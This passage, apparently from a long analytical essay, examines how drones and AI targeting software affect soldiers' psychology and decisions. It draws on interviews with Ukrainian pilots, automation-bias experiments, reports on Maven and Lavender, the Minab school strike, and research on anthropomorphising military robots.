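Ukrainian pilots fly much smaller drones than Reaper crews do, from much closer to the enemy, and some kill far more often. No representative study of the mental health of Ukrainian FPV crews exists yet, according to Valentin Kovalski, a reserve officer quoted in Adevărul's *Sindromul „cerului sfâșiat”. Cum remodelează dronele psihicul militarilor* (2026). The best evidence therefore comes from interviews, and pilots who agree to talk to reporters may not be typical.

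The Kyiv Independent's *'You try not to look at the face'* draws on the accounts of six former drone pilots. Dmytro Havinskyi, who had also served in the infantry, said that the video feed worked like a filter and made killing less haunting afterwards. Serhii, who thinks he killed about 130 people, said the screen spared him the smell of corpses and the screams. Both accounts support the idea that screens make killing easier to bear. But Havinskyi also had a rule never to look at a Russian soldier's face before killing him, which he wouldn't have needed if the screen had already stopped him from seeing the soldier as a person.

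Yehor, who commanded a drone company in the Azov Brigade, seems to have come to dehumanise Russians mostly away from the screen. In 2022 he treated the wounds of a surrendering Russian. Since then, he said, his ability to see Russians as human had fallen "to zero". He had watched his best friend die beside him, and he now compared dead Russian soldiers to biological waste. He attributed this to hatred, though he added that there was no pity "especially through a monitor". His contempt fits the form of dehumanisation that likens people to animals better than the colder form that likens them to machines, which people usually expect from screens. An Australian operator quoted in Večernji list's *Mladić koji se bori za Ukrajinu* sounds closer to the colder form. He said he felt nothing after his first kill, as if he had run a toy into someone.

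Havinskyi's own case is the clearest example of distress that did not prevent a killing. Near Bakhmut in 2023 he badly wounded a Russian soldier in the leg. As the man tried to crawl behind cover, Havinskyi was ordered to kill him. He thought finishing off the wounded was wrong, but he dropped a second grenade anyway. Serhii also opposed killing wounded soldiers at first but came to see it as necessary. The law protects soldiers whose wounds have put them out of the fight, and Nadia Volkova, director of the Ukrainian Legal Advisory Group, told the Kyiv Independent that drones have not changed this. She thinks drones have made such violations easier to commit but also easier to prove, because crews film their strikes.

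Drone pilots in the war in Ukraine can be in danger themselves, which makes it harder to tell whether the screen makes killing easier. In Ward's *'In war you can't start over'*, the drone operator Kateryna Avdieieva rejects the comparison with video games and describes operating about a kilometre from Russian lines. A crew that relieved hers later got into a firefight with Russian infantry. Each side now hunts the other's pilots. The philosophers' picture of a drone pilot who kills from complete safety fits a Reaper crew in the United States much better than Avdieieva. A pilot in her position may fire readily out of fear or anger, rather than because of the screen.

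Some pilots do talk about killing as a game. Mariia, one of the six, said that in her crew it was "like scoring a point", and called the excitement a way of protecting herself. Ukraine also awards points to drone units, as it does to ground-robot units. Drone units earn theirs for hits they can confirm on video, including kills. Večernji list, retelling a report in The Times, says that Fedorov, as defence minister, set a goal of killing 50,000 Russians a month, but the article also describes that figure as casualties, which would include the wounded.

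Rai and colleagues found that dehumanisation matters when the motive for violence is gain, and points give a unit something to gain from a death. The parallel with the $2 million thumb is loose, because the points buy the unit drones that may keep its own soldiers alive. If the scheme does change behaviour, it probably does so in marginal cases, such as a wounded man whom a crew could leave alone or someone who might be a civilian. The prices matter too, since a scheme that paid more for a prisoner than for a body would reward restraint. Researchers with access to the strike footage could compare how units treated wounded and surrendering soldiers before and after the points began. Mariia's remark can't settle whether the points change behaviour, because she was describing how a crew keeps up its spirits.

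### Between too little feeling and too much

Devitt offers a way to arrange these reactions, borrowed from Aristotle's idea of virtue as a mean between two vices. At one end is moral disengagement, in which operators lack a sense of responsibility for what they do. In the middle is moral engagement, in which they feel responsible. At the other end is moral injury, in which they feel more responsible than their part in a large targeting system warrants. One route to injury is to become what Devitt calls an extreme moral witness, someone who experiences the target's humanity so intensely that killing the target violates their own beliefs. Bryant's account comes close to this. (Another route, in which operators take the blame for a system's failures, belongs with the question of responsibility.)

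The scale is useful because it covers two ways armed forces can fail. An army that worries only about pilots becoming callous may end up with traumatised ones, and vice versa. But not everyone fits at a single point on the scale. Havinskyi avoided looking at faces, which is a form of disengagement, yet still felt something "lingering" inside him years later. He seems to have been at both ends at once, or to have moved from one to the other. Calling moral injury an excess of responsibility also assumes that the injured person did nothing seriously wrong, but a pilot who can't forget killing a wounded man may be judging the act correctly.

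Devitt lets each country decide how much of a target's humanity its operators should experience, and asks only that the country choose a standard and design its systems to meet it. One proposal is to have AI reduce the disturbing footage operators see, much as social-media companies filter violent posts before human moderators view them. Software could assess the damage after a strike, or divide the worst images among a team. This would probably spare operators suffering, but it would also hide the consequences from them, which Bandura thought was one way people escape their own conscience.

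### When nobody watches

All the pilots described here saw the people they killed. When a weapon selects its own target and has no radio link, nobody needs to see the victim. In the reported test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, the operators had no video. For such weapons, the argument's first step, that distance hides the victim, is true. Operators don't need Havinskyi's rule about faces, and they can also tell themselves that the software chose the target.

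It is less clear that the other steps follow. All of Rutchick's remote students had a video link, so his experiment can't show what people do when they press a button and see nothing. Adding a group without a picture would be an easy and useful test. For generations, gunners have also killed people they could not see. Someone who moves from a howitzer to an FPV drone sees more of the enemy, and autonomy would take that view away again. A gun crew knows where it aimed, but the person who launches an autonomous weapon may know only the area and the kinds of object that the software will attack.

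Losing the view matters most in the last few seconds, when a pilot could still spare a man who raises his hands. A drone flying without a link will spare him only if its software reliably recognises surrender. A pilot can also use those seconds badly. Yehor said he had cheered as wounded Russians tried to shoot themselves. Software doesn't feel hatred, but a drone can still kill a wounded man if its software can't tell that he is out of the fight.

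Autonomy would probably make crews healthier, since they would not see the people killed. An army that judged remote warfare by its pilots' health would count this as progress, even if the drones were killing more people whom a pilot would have spared. Armed forces that want to protect crews from what they see could more safely cut the footage crews have to watch after a strike than their view before it, when they can still call it off.

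## How machine advice affects the decision to strike

A crew that can see its target clearly may be looking at it only because software put it on a list. Suppose the software lists a warehouse as a weapons store and ranks it near the top of the day's targets, with a map and a suggested bomb. An officer reads the entry, notices nothing odd and approves it. The officer has formally decided to bomb the warehouse, but whether they have also judged that it holds weapons depends on what they checked. If they checked nothing, no person has made that judgment.

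### Why people approve without judging

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two kinds of error that result from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice, as when an officer bombs a warehouse because the software mislabelled it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, the officer doesn't ask whether the building also houses a clinic, because they assume the software would have flagged one. Relying on a machine is a bias only when people rely on it more than its accuracy warrants, since people who follow a reliable machine will often do better than people who ignore it.

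More reliable machines can make the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has checked 200 nominations without finding a mistake has little reason to check the next one carefully. Relying on the machine can also become standard practice. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people after the system's automatic tracking and identification failed. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the accidents partly to the equipment and partly to an established practice of defaulting to its automatic settings.

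People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988, the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Telling officers to distrust their software would therefore prevent some wrongful strikes and cause others.

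Time pressure makes it harder to check the software's advice, even for an officer who wants to. An officer with 20 minutes could ask for a recent satellite picture of the warehouse, but an officer with one minute can only reread the software's summary, which will repeat any mistake in the data behind it.

A ranked list also limits judgement by determining which options a commander ever sees, a problem that an article in War on the Rocks, a defence-analysis site, calls the "triage trap". An officer who reviews every entry carefully can reject the warehouse but still can't compare it with a target that the software left out. Whether the software recommends a decision may also matter. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, cite a 2007 experiment in which people using a highly reliable system made fewer correct decisions when it recommended a decision than when it only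 supplied information. They conclude that such recommendations help when they are right, but do more harm than plain information when they are wrong.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) is an early and much-cited test of machine advice about killing. In it, 135 people played drone operators and were reminded that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then keep or change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

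When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 58.3% of their identifications and 61.9% of their decisions about whether to fire. Their first answers had been right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. When it agreed, they kept their answers 98.8% of the time. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen did not affect how often they reversed their answers.

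In the second experiment, 423 people did the same task online with three versions of the robot. Participants reversed 67.3% of identifications and 66.7% of decisions about whether to fire when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is below chance. A humanlike manner had little effect on how often people reversed their identifications. The rate was 67.9% for a talking humanoid, 68.9% for a talking machine with a camera, and 65.1% for a machine that showed its answer in a text box. Targeting software with no humanlike features could probably sway people almost as much.

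These numbers don't show what a trained officer would do. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task doesn't resemble real methods of detecting threats. They also didn't test a human adviser, so they may have measured how readily unsure people accept any second opinion. In the first experiment, participants who changed their answer had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs.

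Participants in the second experiment also rated the robot as more capable than themselves. That belief gave them good reason to switch, but it was mistaken. The robot had told them it could be wrong, and it disagreed with them half the time. If its errors had been unrelated to theirs, a robot that was right nine times in ten would have disagreed with the first group in only about a third of rounds. But nobody told participants how well they were doing, so those who thought they were guessing could hardly have noticed that the robot disagreed too often to be that accurate.

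People resist wrong advice better when they can check it. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. After each answer, most respondents received advice that they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. Their predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most.

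Horowitz and Kahn think the curve arises because people who know a little about a technology overestimate how well they understand it, while experts know when to doubt it. But the curve includes every change of mind, even from a wrong answer to a right one, so it measures how much people relied on the AI and only indirectly how often they relied on it too much. The survey also dates from 2022, when far fewer people had knowingly used AI, so its middle group may not resemble people with moderate experience today.

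In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to prove the advice wrong. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2% for the young civilians. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the AI as thoroughly tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to the civilians.

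Training may explain the cadets' better performance, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. The statistical model adjusts for this difference, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets were no better at accepting correct advice. Both groups failed to switch to it in about 45% of rounds, although that figure seems to include people who already had the right answer.

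The cadets' 8.3% is lower than the 58.3% in Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment partly because the two studies counted different rounds. Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds in which the robot disagreed with the participant, while Kahn and colleagues counted every easier round with wrong AI advice, including those in which the cadet had already made the same mistake. The cadets also had the aircraft and a guide in front of them, whereas Holbrook and colleagues' participants had to rely on their memory of a symbol that had vanished.

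To overrule a machine, a person needs a reason that doesn't come from the machine. Arab News reports that in 1983 the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov refused to report a confirmed attack when his early-warning system showed five incoming American missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov couldn't check for launches himself, but he knew that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles. An officer who approves targets needs similar outside knowledge, for example from a recent photograph or a colleague who knows the town.

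### Advice about which deaths to accept

A machine's advice can influence an officer's moral judgment of how many bystanders may be endangered to destroy a truck, as well as the factual judgment of whether the truck carries shells. Salatino and colleagues designed a task to study this moral influence with 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Each cadet saw a grid representing a radar screen, where pale cells marked groups of allies and a white cell sometimes marked an enemy. If the cadet spared the enemy, five allies would die. Attacking would kill the enemy, but would probably also kill allies if they were close by. The cadets had no help in some rounds, and in others the system gave them information or recommended a decision.

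*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), a later paper from Salatino's group, reports an experiment in which military cadets acted as drone operators. They worked without AI, with an "aggressive" AI and with a "conservative" one. When attacking the enemy risked collateral damage, the AI's input influenced their decisions. The experiment also measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's actions. A common indirect method is to ask people how much time passed between their action and its effect, because the gap seems shorter when they feel they caused the effect. By the indirect measure, the cadets' sense of agency was stronger in the morally difficult rounds. Yet they said they felt less responsible when they worked with either AI, so a cadet can apparently feel like the author of an action and still feel less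 responsible for its result.

These were brief encounters with an unfamiliar machine. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a machine still sways people who know it well. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians would kill about 6 million people in total, and sacrificing all the civilians would kill about 4 million.

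After the cadets made a first choice, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant letting civilians die. Thirty of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their answer, including 49% of those with a robot assistant and 48% of those with a human one. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About two-thirds of the cadets ended with their first choice, and nearly all the rest had become more protective of civilians.

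Tossell and colleagues found little sign of blind obedience, and at most 8% of the cadets' explanations amounted to "just following" the adviser. Some were openly suspicious of the robot, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But the cadets always heard the two pieces of advice in the same order, so the second may have worked so well because it matched what many already believed. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, which would have shown how many people change their minds just because they are asked again.

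The robot in this study was no more persuasive than a person, which is some reassurance. But a human adviser usually influences one commander at a time. The same software installed in every headquarters would sway all of an army's commanders in the same direction, even when its advice was bad.

### What a fast tempo does and does not prove

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. War on the Rocks calculates that this left roughly 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That is simply the number of seconds in a day divided by 1,000, so it assumes that one reviewer or team took the targets one after another and started when the war did. A better formula allows for people who work in parallel:

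review time per target = reviewers × minutes each ÷ targets

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 reviewers each spend ten hours on a list of 1,000 targets. Each target then gets an average of 60 minutes of staff time. With only ten reviewers, it gets six minutes. If the 100 reviewers had five such days before the war began, it gets five hours. But if five people must review every target, say a lawyer, a planner and three analysts, 60 minutes of staff time gives each of them only 12 minutes. The targets of a thousand strikes in a day could therefore have been reviewed carefully or hardly at all. Even a high average doesn't prove that the review was careful, because reviewers might spend a whole morning on a bunker beside a hospital and one minute on a building that the database has listed as a barracks for ten years.

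Tempo matters more for the number of mistakes. If a wrongful strike is one on something that isn't the military target the approving officer took it for, then:

wrongful strikes = nominations × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

The numbers below are also invented.

| | Nominations | Error rate | Share of errors caught | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without software | 100 | 10% | 90% | 1 |
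| Software, careful review | 1,000 | 5% | 90% | 5 |
| Software, hurried review | 1,000 | 5% | 50% | 25 |
| Better software, hurried review | 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 5 |

Software with careful review is wrong half as often per nomination as the staff without software, but it leads to five times as many wrongful strikes because there are ten times as many nominations. A general who said that the software made targeting more precise and a critic who said that it led to more mistaken killings would both be telling the truth. Deciding between them requires knowing whether, without the software, the army would have attacked fewer targets or just as many with worse information.

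The table also treats the error rate and the share of errors caught as independent, but they may be linked. If better software makes reviewers less watchful, as Lyell and Coiera's review suggests it could, they might catch only 10% of its errors. The better software would then lead to nine wrongful strikes instead of five. Where reviewers rely on the same faulty records as the software, they may catch almost none of its errors, however long they take.

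### Gaza and the Iran campaign

Israeli forces in Gaza have reportedly used several systems to propose targets, including Gospel and Lavender. Arab News cites reports that analysts used to produce roughly 50 targets a year, and that with these systems they could produce 100 in a single day. The Israeli outlet +972 reported that Lavender generated vast lists of targets, which people checked only cursorily. In April 2024 the Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence, and said it was not a list of people cleared for attack. In both accounts analysts consulted Lavender about suspected militants, but the accounts differ on whether it nominated people as targets and how much checking followed.

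Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, automation bias may be the wrong diagnosis. Suppose commanders accept an 80% chance of having the right man. An officer who approves a strike at 80% is then following the rule, and one such approval in five will be a mistake if the score is accurate. Training that officer to be more sceptical of the software would do little good unless the commanders also changed the rule.

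The main tool in the Iran campaign was the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. It combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images and intercepted signals. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the system also recommends weapons and uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. A ready-made justification could make it easier to approve a strike without judging it, because the lawyer reviewing it starts from an argument in favour.

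American officials insist that people stay in charge. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Both statements could be true even if those humans were as "ornamental" as Bode feared. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

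### The school in Minab

One of the targets on that first day was an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people there, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of how it happened is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The Pentagon has not released the inquiry's report.

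According to these officials, the school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By 2017 new walls separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the building as a Guard facility. Staff fed the site into Maven along with other possible targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take hours, but Maven cut much of the work to several minutes.

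Sources disagree about how far AI was to blame. Former officials told the news site Semafor that humans were at fault for giving Maven stale data. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that it was almost certainly a strike on given coordinates and that AI was not the main problem. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. But according to the Los Angeles Times article, officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command, which conducted the strike, relied on Maven too much. They expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why.

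These accounts can be reconciled. People created the false record and failed to correct it. Maven then helped turn the record into a recommendation, and some of the people who should have checked it apparently thought the software already had. If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, in which nobody checked because no warning appeared. Kahn and colleagues' experiment couldn't test for such errors, so the West Point cadets' good results are little evidence of how they would have handled Minab. No public evidence shows that AI selected the school by itself, and the claim that staff relied too much on Maven comes from anonymous officials.

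Other safeguards had gone. Hegseth had cut most of the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site, although such reviews had become routine, if not compulsory. A review might have included mapping the civilians nearby. The officials couldn't say whether it would have saved the school, but it might well have, since the school had its own website. In the second formula, losing these reviewers would lower the share of errors caught, whatever software the military used.

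### The case that these tools improve decisions

Defenders of these tools can point out that people made terrible targeting mistakes without them. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. Cooper, quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), argues that AI helps commanders sift vast amounts of data so that they can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". A commander with more data than staff can read may miss the one report that shows a building has changed hands. Software that found the 2019 note about Minab and showed it to an officer would have been very useful.

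Laboratory studies give the argument some support. Salatino and colleagues cite several in which automated systems helped people notice what mattered, ignore what didn't and make fewer errors in complex situations. The tools also save labour. According to Kahn and colleagues, before the war the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An army could use the labour it saves to check each target more thoroughly or to strike more targets, or it could cut staff. In the Iran campaign, the United States seems to have struck more targets and cut staff.

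Since Minab, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Using AI to check nominations as well as produce them is one of several possible remedies for overreliance. It could also encourage officers to assume that the software will alert them if something is wrong, an assumption that seems to have done damage at Minab. The new functions would give that assumption more basis, but officers would still need to know which mistakes the software can't find.

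Most of the evidence for the military's case is about speed and labour, and there is much less about accuracy. According to Pentagon figures reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions such as poor weather, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. The software has probably improved since then, and the figures concern recognising objects in images, which was not what went wrong at Minab. A fair test would compare wrongful strikes per nomination with and without the software, and record how many nominations reviewers rejected. If reviewers reject almost nothing, the software may be excellent or they may have stopped checking. To tell which, a commander could add some known errors to the list, such as a school labelled as a barracks, and count how many the reviewers catch before anyone can act on them.

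## How soldiers come to see machines as comrades or superiors

An officer can regularly follow a machine's advice and still see the machine as a tool. Johnson describes how soldiers could instead come to see it as a member of the team, or even as a source of moral authority. Soldiers take risks to protect comrades, so if they treat machines as comrades, they may give them some of the concern they owe to people. If they treat machines as superiors, they obey the machines' decisions and take on the role of carrying out orders, which machines used to have.

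### From tool to comrade

Soldiers can be fond of a tool without believing that it has intentions or feelings. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) quotes the creed in which US Marines call the rifle "my best friend" and promise that the two "will become part of each other". Anthropomorphism goes further, because it means attributing human qualities, such as intentions or feelings, to something that is not human.

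The psychologist Nicholas Epley and his colleagues proposed three causes of anthropomorphism, and Johnson's account suggests that combat strengthens all of them. One is that people know far more about people than about machines, so they explain a machine's behaviour as they would a person's. If a ground robot stops at a doorway, a soldier can more easily imagine that it doesn't want to go in than work out which sensor has failed. Combat encourages this because the robot often does a job that a soldier used to do. Alexander imagines an infantry squad that uses an autonomous robot as its "point man", the soldier who walks in front and is likely to meet the enemy first.

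People also anthropomorphise when they badly need to predict what something will do, because imagining its intentions gives them a way to do so. In combat, wrongly guessing a drone's next move can get people killed. Machine-learning software is usually too opaque for soldiers to explain its behaviour by how it works, so Johnson expects them to be especially prone to see a mind in it.

The remaining cause is loneliness, since people who lack human company tend to treat objects as companions, and soldiers are often far from home and frightened. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, warns that as AI takes over more tasks, soldiers may work more independently, or beside machines rather than other soldiers. If so, replacing soldiers with robots would give the remaining soldiers more reason to befriend the robots.

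Johnson draws these predictions mostly from research on civilians and calls much of the discussion "conceptual and speculative". Soldiers might also feel too little attachment to a machine. According to Government Executive (2020), Daniel Yurkovich argued in a paper that Marines would mistrust AI systems that they didn't understand and couldn't train with daily. Yurkovich proposed letting the people who will use an AI system help train it in a simulator. That might well overcome the mistrust, but someone who spends months teaching a machine is also likely to grow attached to it.

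### What bomb-disposal teams felt for their robots

The best-known stories of attachment come from teams that used robots to dispose of bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Alexander repeats four of them. Soldiers gave their robots names and genders. They sometimes mourned a destroyed robot like a dead teammate, with something close to a funeral. One team asked a workshop to mend a damaged robot's parts rather than replace them, so that it would still be the same robot. On rare occasions, soldiers put themselves in danger to protect a robot from attack.

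The last of these would matter most for how soldiers fight, but it is an anecdote, and some stories of this kind are poorly sourced. University of Washington Magazine's *Soldiers, robots share a bond, researcher says* repeats one about a robot that received a Purple Heart, a Bronze Star and a 21-gun salute. The story comes from a pseudonymous Reddit comment.

Carpenter's *The Quiet Professional* (2013) draws on interviews with 23 US bomb-disposal personnel, who clearly defined the robot as a tool. The Christian Science Monitor's *For a fallen robot, a 21-gun salute* reports that they were willing to send their robots into minefields, yet named them after wives and girlfriends. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Soldiers can get emotionally attached to robots*, they said they felt angry and even sad when they lost a robot, but that their attachment did not affect their performance. Carpenter concluded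 that they did not expect of robots what they expected of human teammates, even though some ascribed human traits to the machines.

Operators also described the robot as an extension of themselves, which is different from seeing it as a friend. When a robot breaks down, the team leader usually has to put on a bomb suit and deal with the explosive in person, and the operator can feel responsible for that danger. Some of the distress over a lost robot may therefore be concern for a colleague.

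Interviews can't establish whether attachment changed what anyone did, and soldiers have an obvious reason to say that it didn't. Carpenter worries that operators might hesitate to use a robot they care about, and experiments give this worry some support. *Why Care About Robots?* (2018) describes an experiment in which the researcher Kate Darling let people watch small robots called Hexbugs, then asked them to smash the robots. Participants hesitated significantly more when the robot had a name or a lifelike backstory.

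The University of South Australia (2019) reported a test in which people who worked with a personified robot took on more work and personal risk rather than endanger it. Participants who held their robots back achieved about as much as teams that used them, but had to work harder to do so. Armies buy such robots to take risks in a soldier's place, so this kind of attachment would defeat that purpose. But the risks in a test are presumably much milder than those of a minefield. Carpenter's interviewees, who knew the real risks, said they were willing to send the robot.

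### Whether humanising machines dehumanises people

Johnson fears that soldiers who humanise their machines may come to think them more deserving of protection and care than enemy people. Johnson treats dehumanisation as the reverse of anthropomorphism. People tend to see a mind in something that resembles them, that they need to understand or whose company they want, and to overlook the mind of a person when none of these applies. A soldier might therefore see a mind in the robot that shares the trench but not in a distant enemy on a screen. Johnson adds that having power over a weaker enemy may make soldiers even more inclined to dehumanise them.

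This explains how a soldier could humanise a robot and dehumanise an enemy, but not why one would cause the other. Reviewers of Johnson's article raised another objection, that soldiers in all-human teams may also value their teammates above their enemies. Johnson accepts this but replies that the preference is less troubling when the teammate is a person.

It would also be hard to tell when a soldier was acting on a preference for the machine. Suppose a ground robot and a wounded prisoner are both stranded near the front, and the only vehicle has room for one. A soldier who takes the robot may be fond of it, or may know that the unit needs it to bring up water tomorrow. The prisoner stays behind either way, but only fondness would support Johnson's theory.

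In the closest test, Sari Nijssen, Markus Paulus and colleagues gave participants dilemmas in which they could sacrifice one individual to save a group of human strangers. According to Boing Boing, that individual was a human, an obvious machine or a humanoid robot that the researchers had humanised to various degrees. The more feelings participants attributed to the robot, the less willing they were to sacrifice it. *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019) reports Nijssen's conclusion that people sometimes give robots moral value, which may conflict with the robots' purpose of helping humans.

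The participants made hypothetical choices about strangers and had no history with the robot. The effect might be stronger in war, where soldiers may have a bond with the machine and little sympathy for the people on the other side. It might equally be impossible to detect, because soldiers are prepared to kill an enemy even when they have no robot to protect.

Other studies of civilians have looked for a direct link between humanising machines and dehumanising people. *Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* reports four studies in which people more inclined to anthropomorphise were also more inclined to dehumanise others and to support dehumanising policies. That correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. Kim and McGill (2024) set out to test for a causal link in *AI-induced dehumanization*. They propose that people place a machine that seems to have feelings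 in the same mental category as humans. Because the machine still seems less than fully human, they suggest, it lowers people's general idea of what members of that category are like.

In one study, 195 people watched a video of the humanoid robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance attributed more of a mind to it. They were also more supportive of treating workers poorly, such as by replacing factory meals with nutrition shakes or housing staff in tiny capsule rooms. Their support averaged 3.04 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.64 for those who saw the parkour.

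In another study, 280 people had a chance to win their choice of an Amazon or Costco gift card. Some first read that AI could respond to emotions with remarkable empathy, while the others read that it couldn't really feel. Everyone then read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses. About 65% of those who had read about empathetic AI chose the Amazon card, compared with 52% of the others.

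The link seems to be causal, at least for civilians, though the effects are modest and Kim and McGill measured them each time in a single online survey. Their other results suggest that many military machines wouldn't have this effect. When they told participants that Atlas also had infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray vision, the effect reversed, and those who saw the dance dehumanised people less than those who saw the parkour. Kim and McGill think that superhuman abilities remind people that a machine is a different kind of thing from a human. A separate study found that reading about a virtual therapist made participants see other people as less human, but reading about a program that diagnosed illnesses did not.

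A drone with a thermal camera is more like the superhuman Atlas than the virtual therapist, and targeting software is more like the diagnosis program. The risk would be greater with a sympathetic assistant built to keep up soldiers' morale. Even then, Kim and McGill's effect lowered people's view of humans in general, so it would presumably apply to a soldier's comrades as well as the enemy. Johnson's fear is specifically about how soldiers see the enemy, and none of these studies tested that.

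Johnson does not want to ban humanlike machines, and calls the evidence that anthropomorphism leads to riskier behaviour and accidents "anecdotal". *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World* even recommends a little anthropomorphism. Units could name their machines or hold competitions between people and machines, which might encourage soldiers to look after and recover the equipment, as they do military dogs. But the article treats the machines as replaceable and reserves ritual for people.

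### Centaurs and minotaurs

Defence planners usually imagine teams in which people are in charge. The American analyst Paul Scharre called such a team a "centaur", after the mythical creature that is half human and half horse. The person contributes judgement and flexibility, and the machine contributes speed, strength and sensors. One of Scharre's examples is C-RAM, a radar-guided Gatling gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. The gun can find and destroy targets without supervision, but US doctrine requires a person to authorise it to fire.

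Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect that in many human-machine teams AI will make the decisions and people will do the physical work. They call these minotaur teams, after the mythical creature with a bull's head on a man's body. They argue that computers have progressed faster at tasks people find intellectually hard, such as chess or sorting large amounts of data, than at tasks any child can do, such as walking through mud or picking up an awkward object. It may therefore be easier to replace the officer who chooses a gun's targets than the soldier who loads it.

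In some civilian firms, software already directs human workers. In Amazon's warehouses, software decides where to store each product and tells workers, through handheld devices, what to fetch and where to find it. Products have no fixed place on the shelves, so the workers couldn't find them without the software. An artillery unit would work much the same way if its soldiers hauled and loaded the shells while a computer allocated the targets.

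A machine that is officially an assistant could also become a superior without being formally given authority. When Sparrow and Henschke wrote, the US Army was developing an infantry headset that overlays tactical information on what a soldier sees, and wanted AI that could detect targets and make predictions for it. If the headset marks a figure in a window as a threat, a soldier who wrongly ignores the mark endangers the whole squad and will have to explain that decision, while one who wrongly trusts it has done what most of the squad would have done. Sparrow and Henschke expect soldiers to treat advice from reliable AI like orders, especially when the AI draws on sensors that they can't see. They suspect that C-RAM is already a minotaur, because the person who authorises it to fire is unlikely to overrule it.

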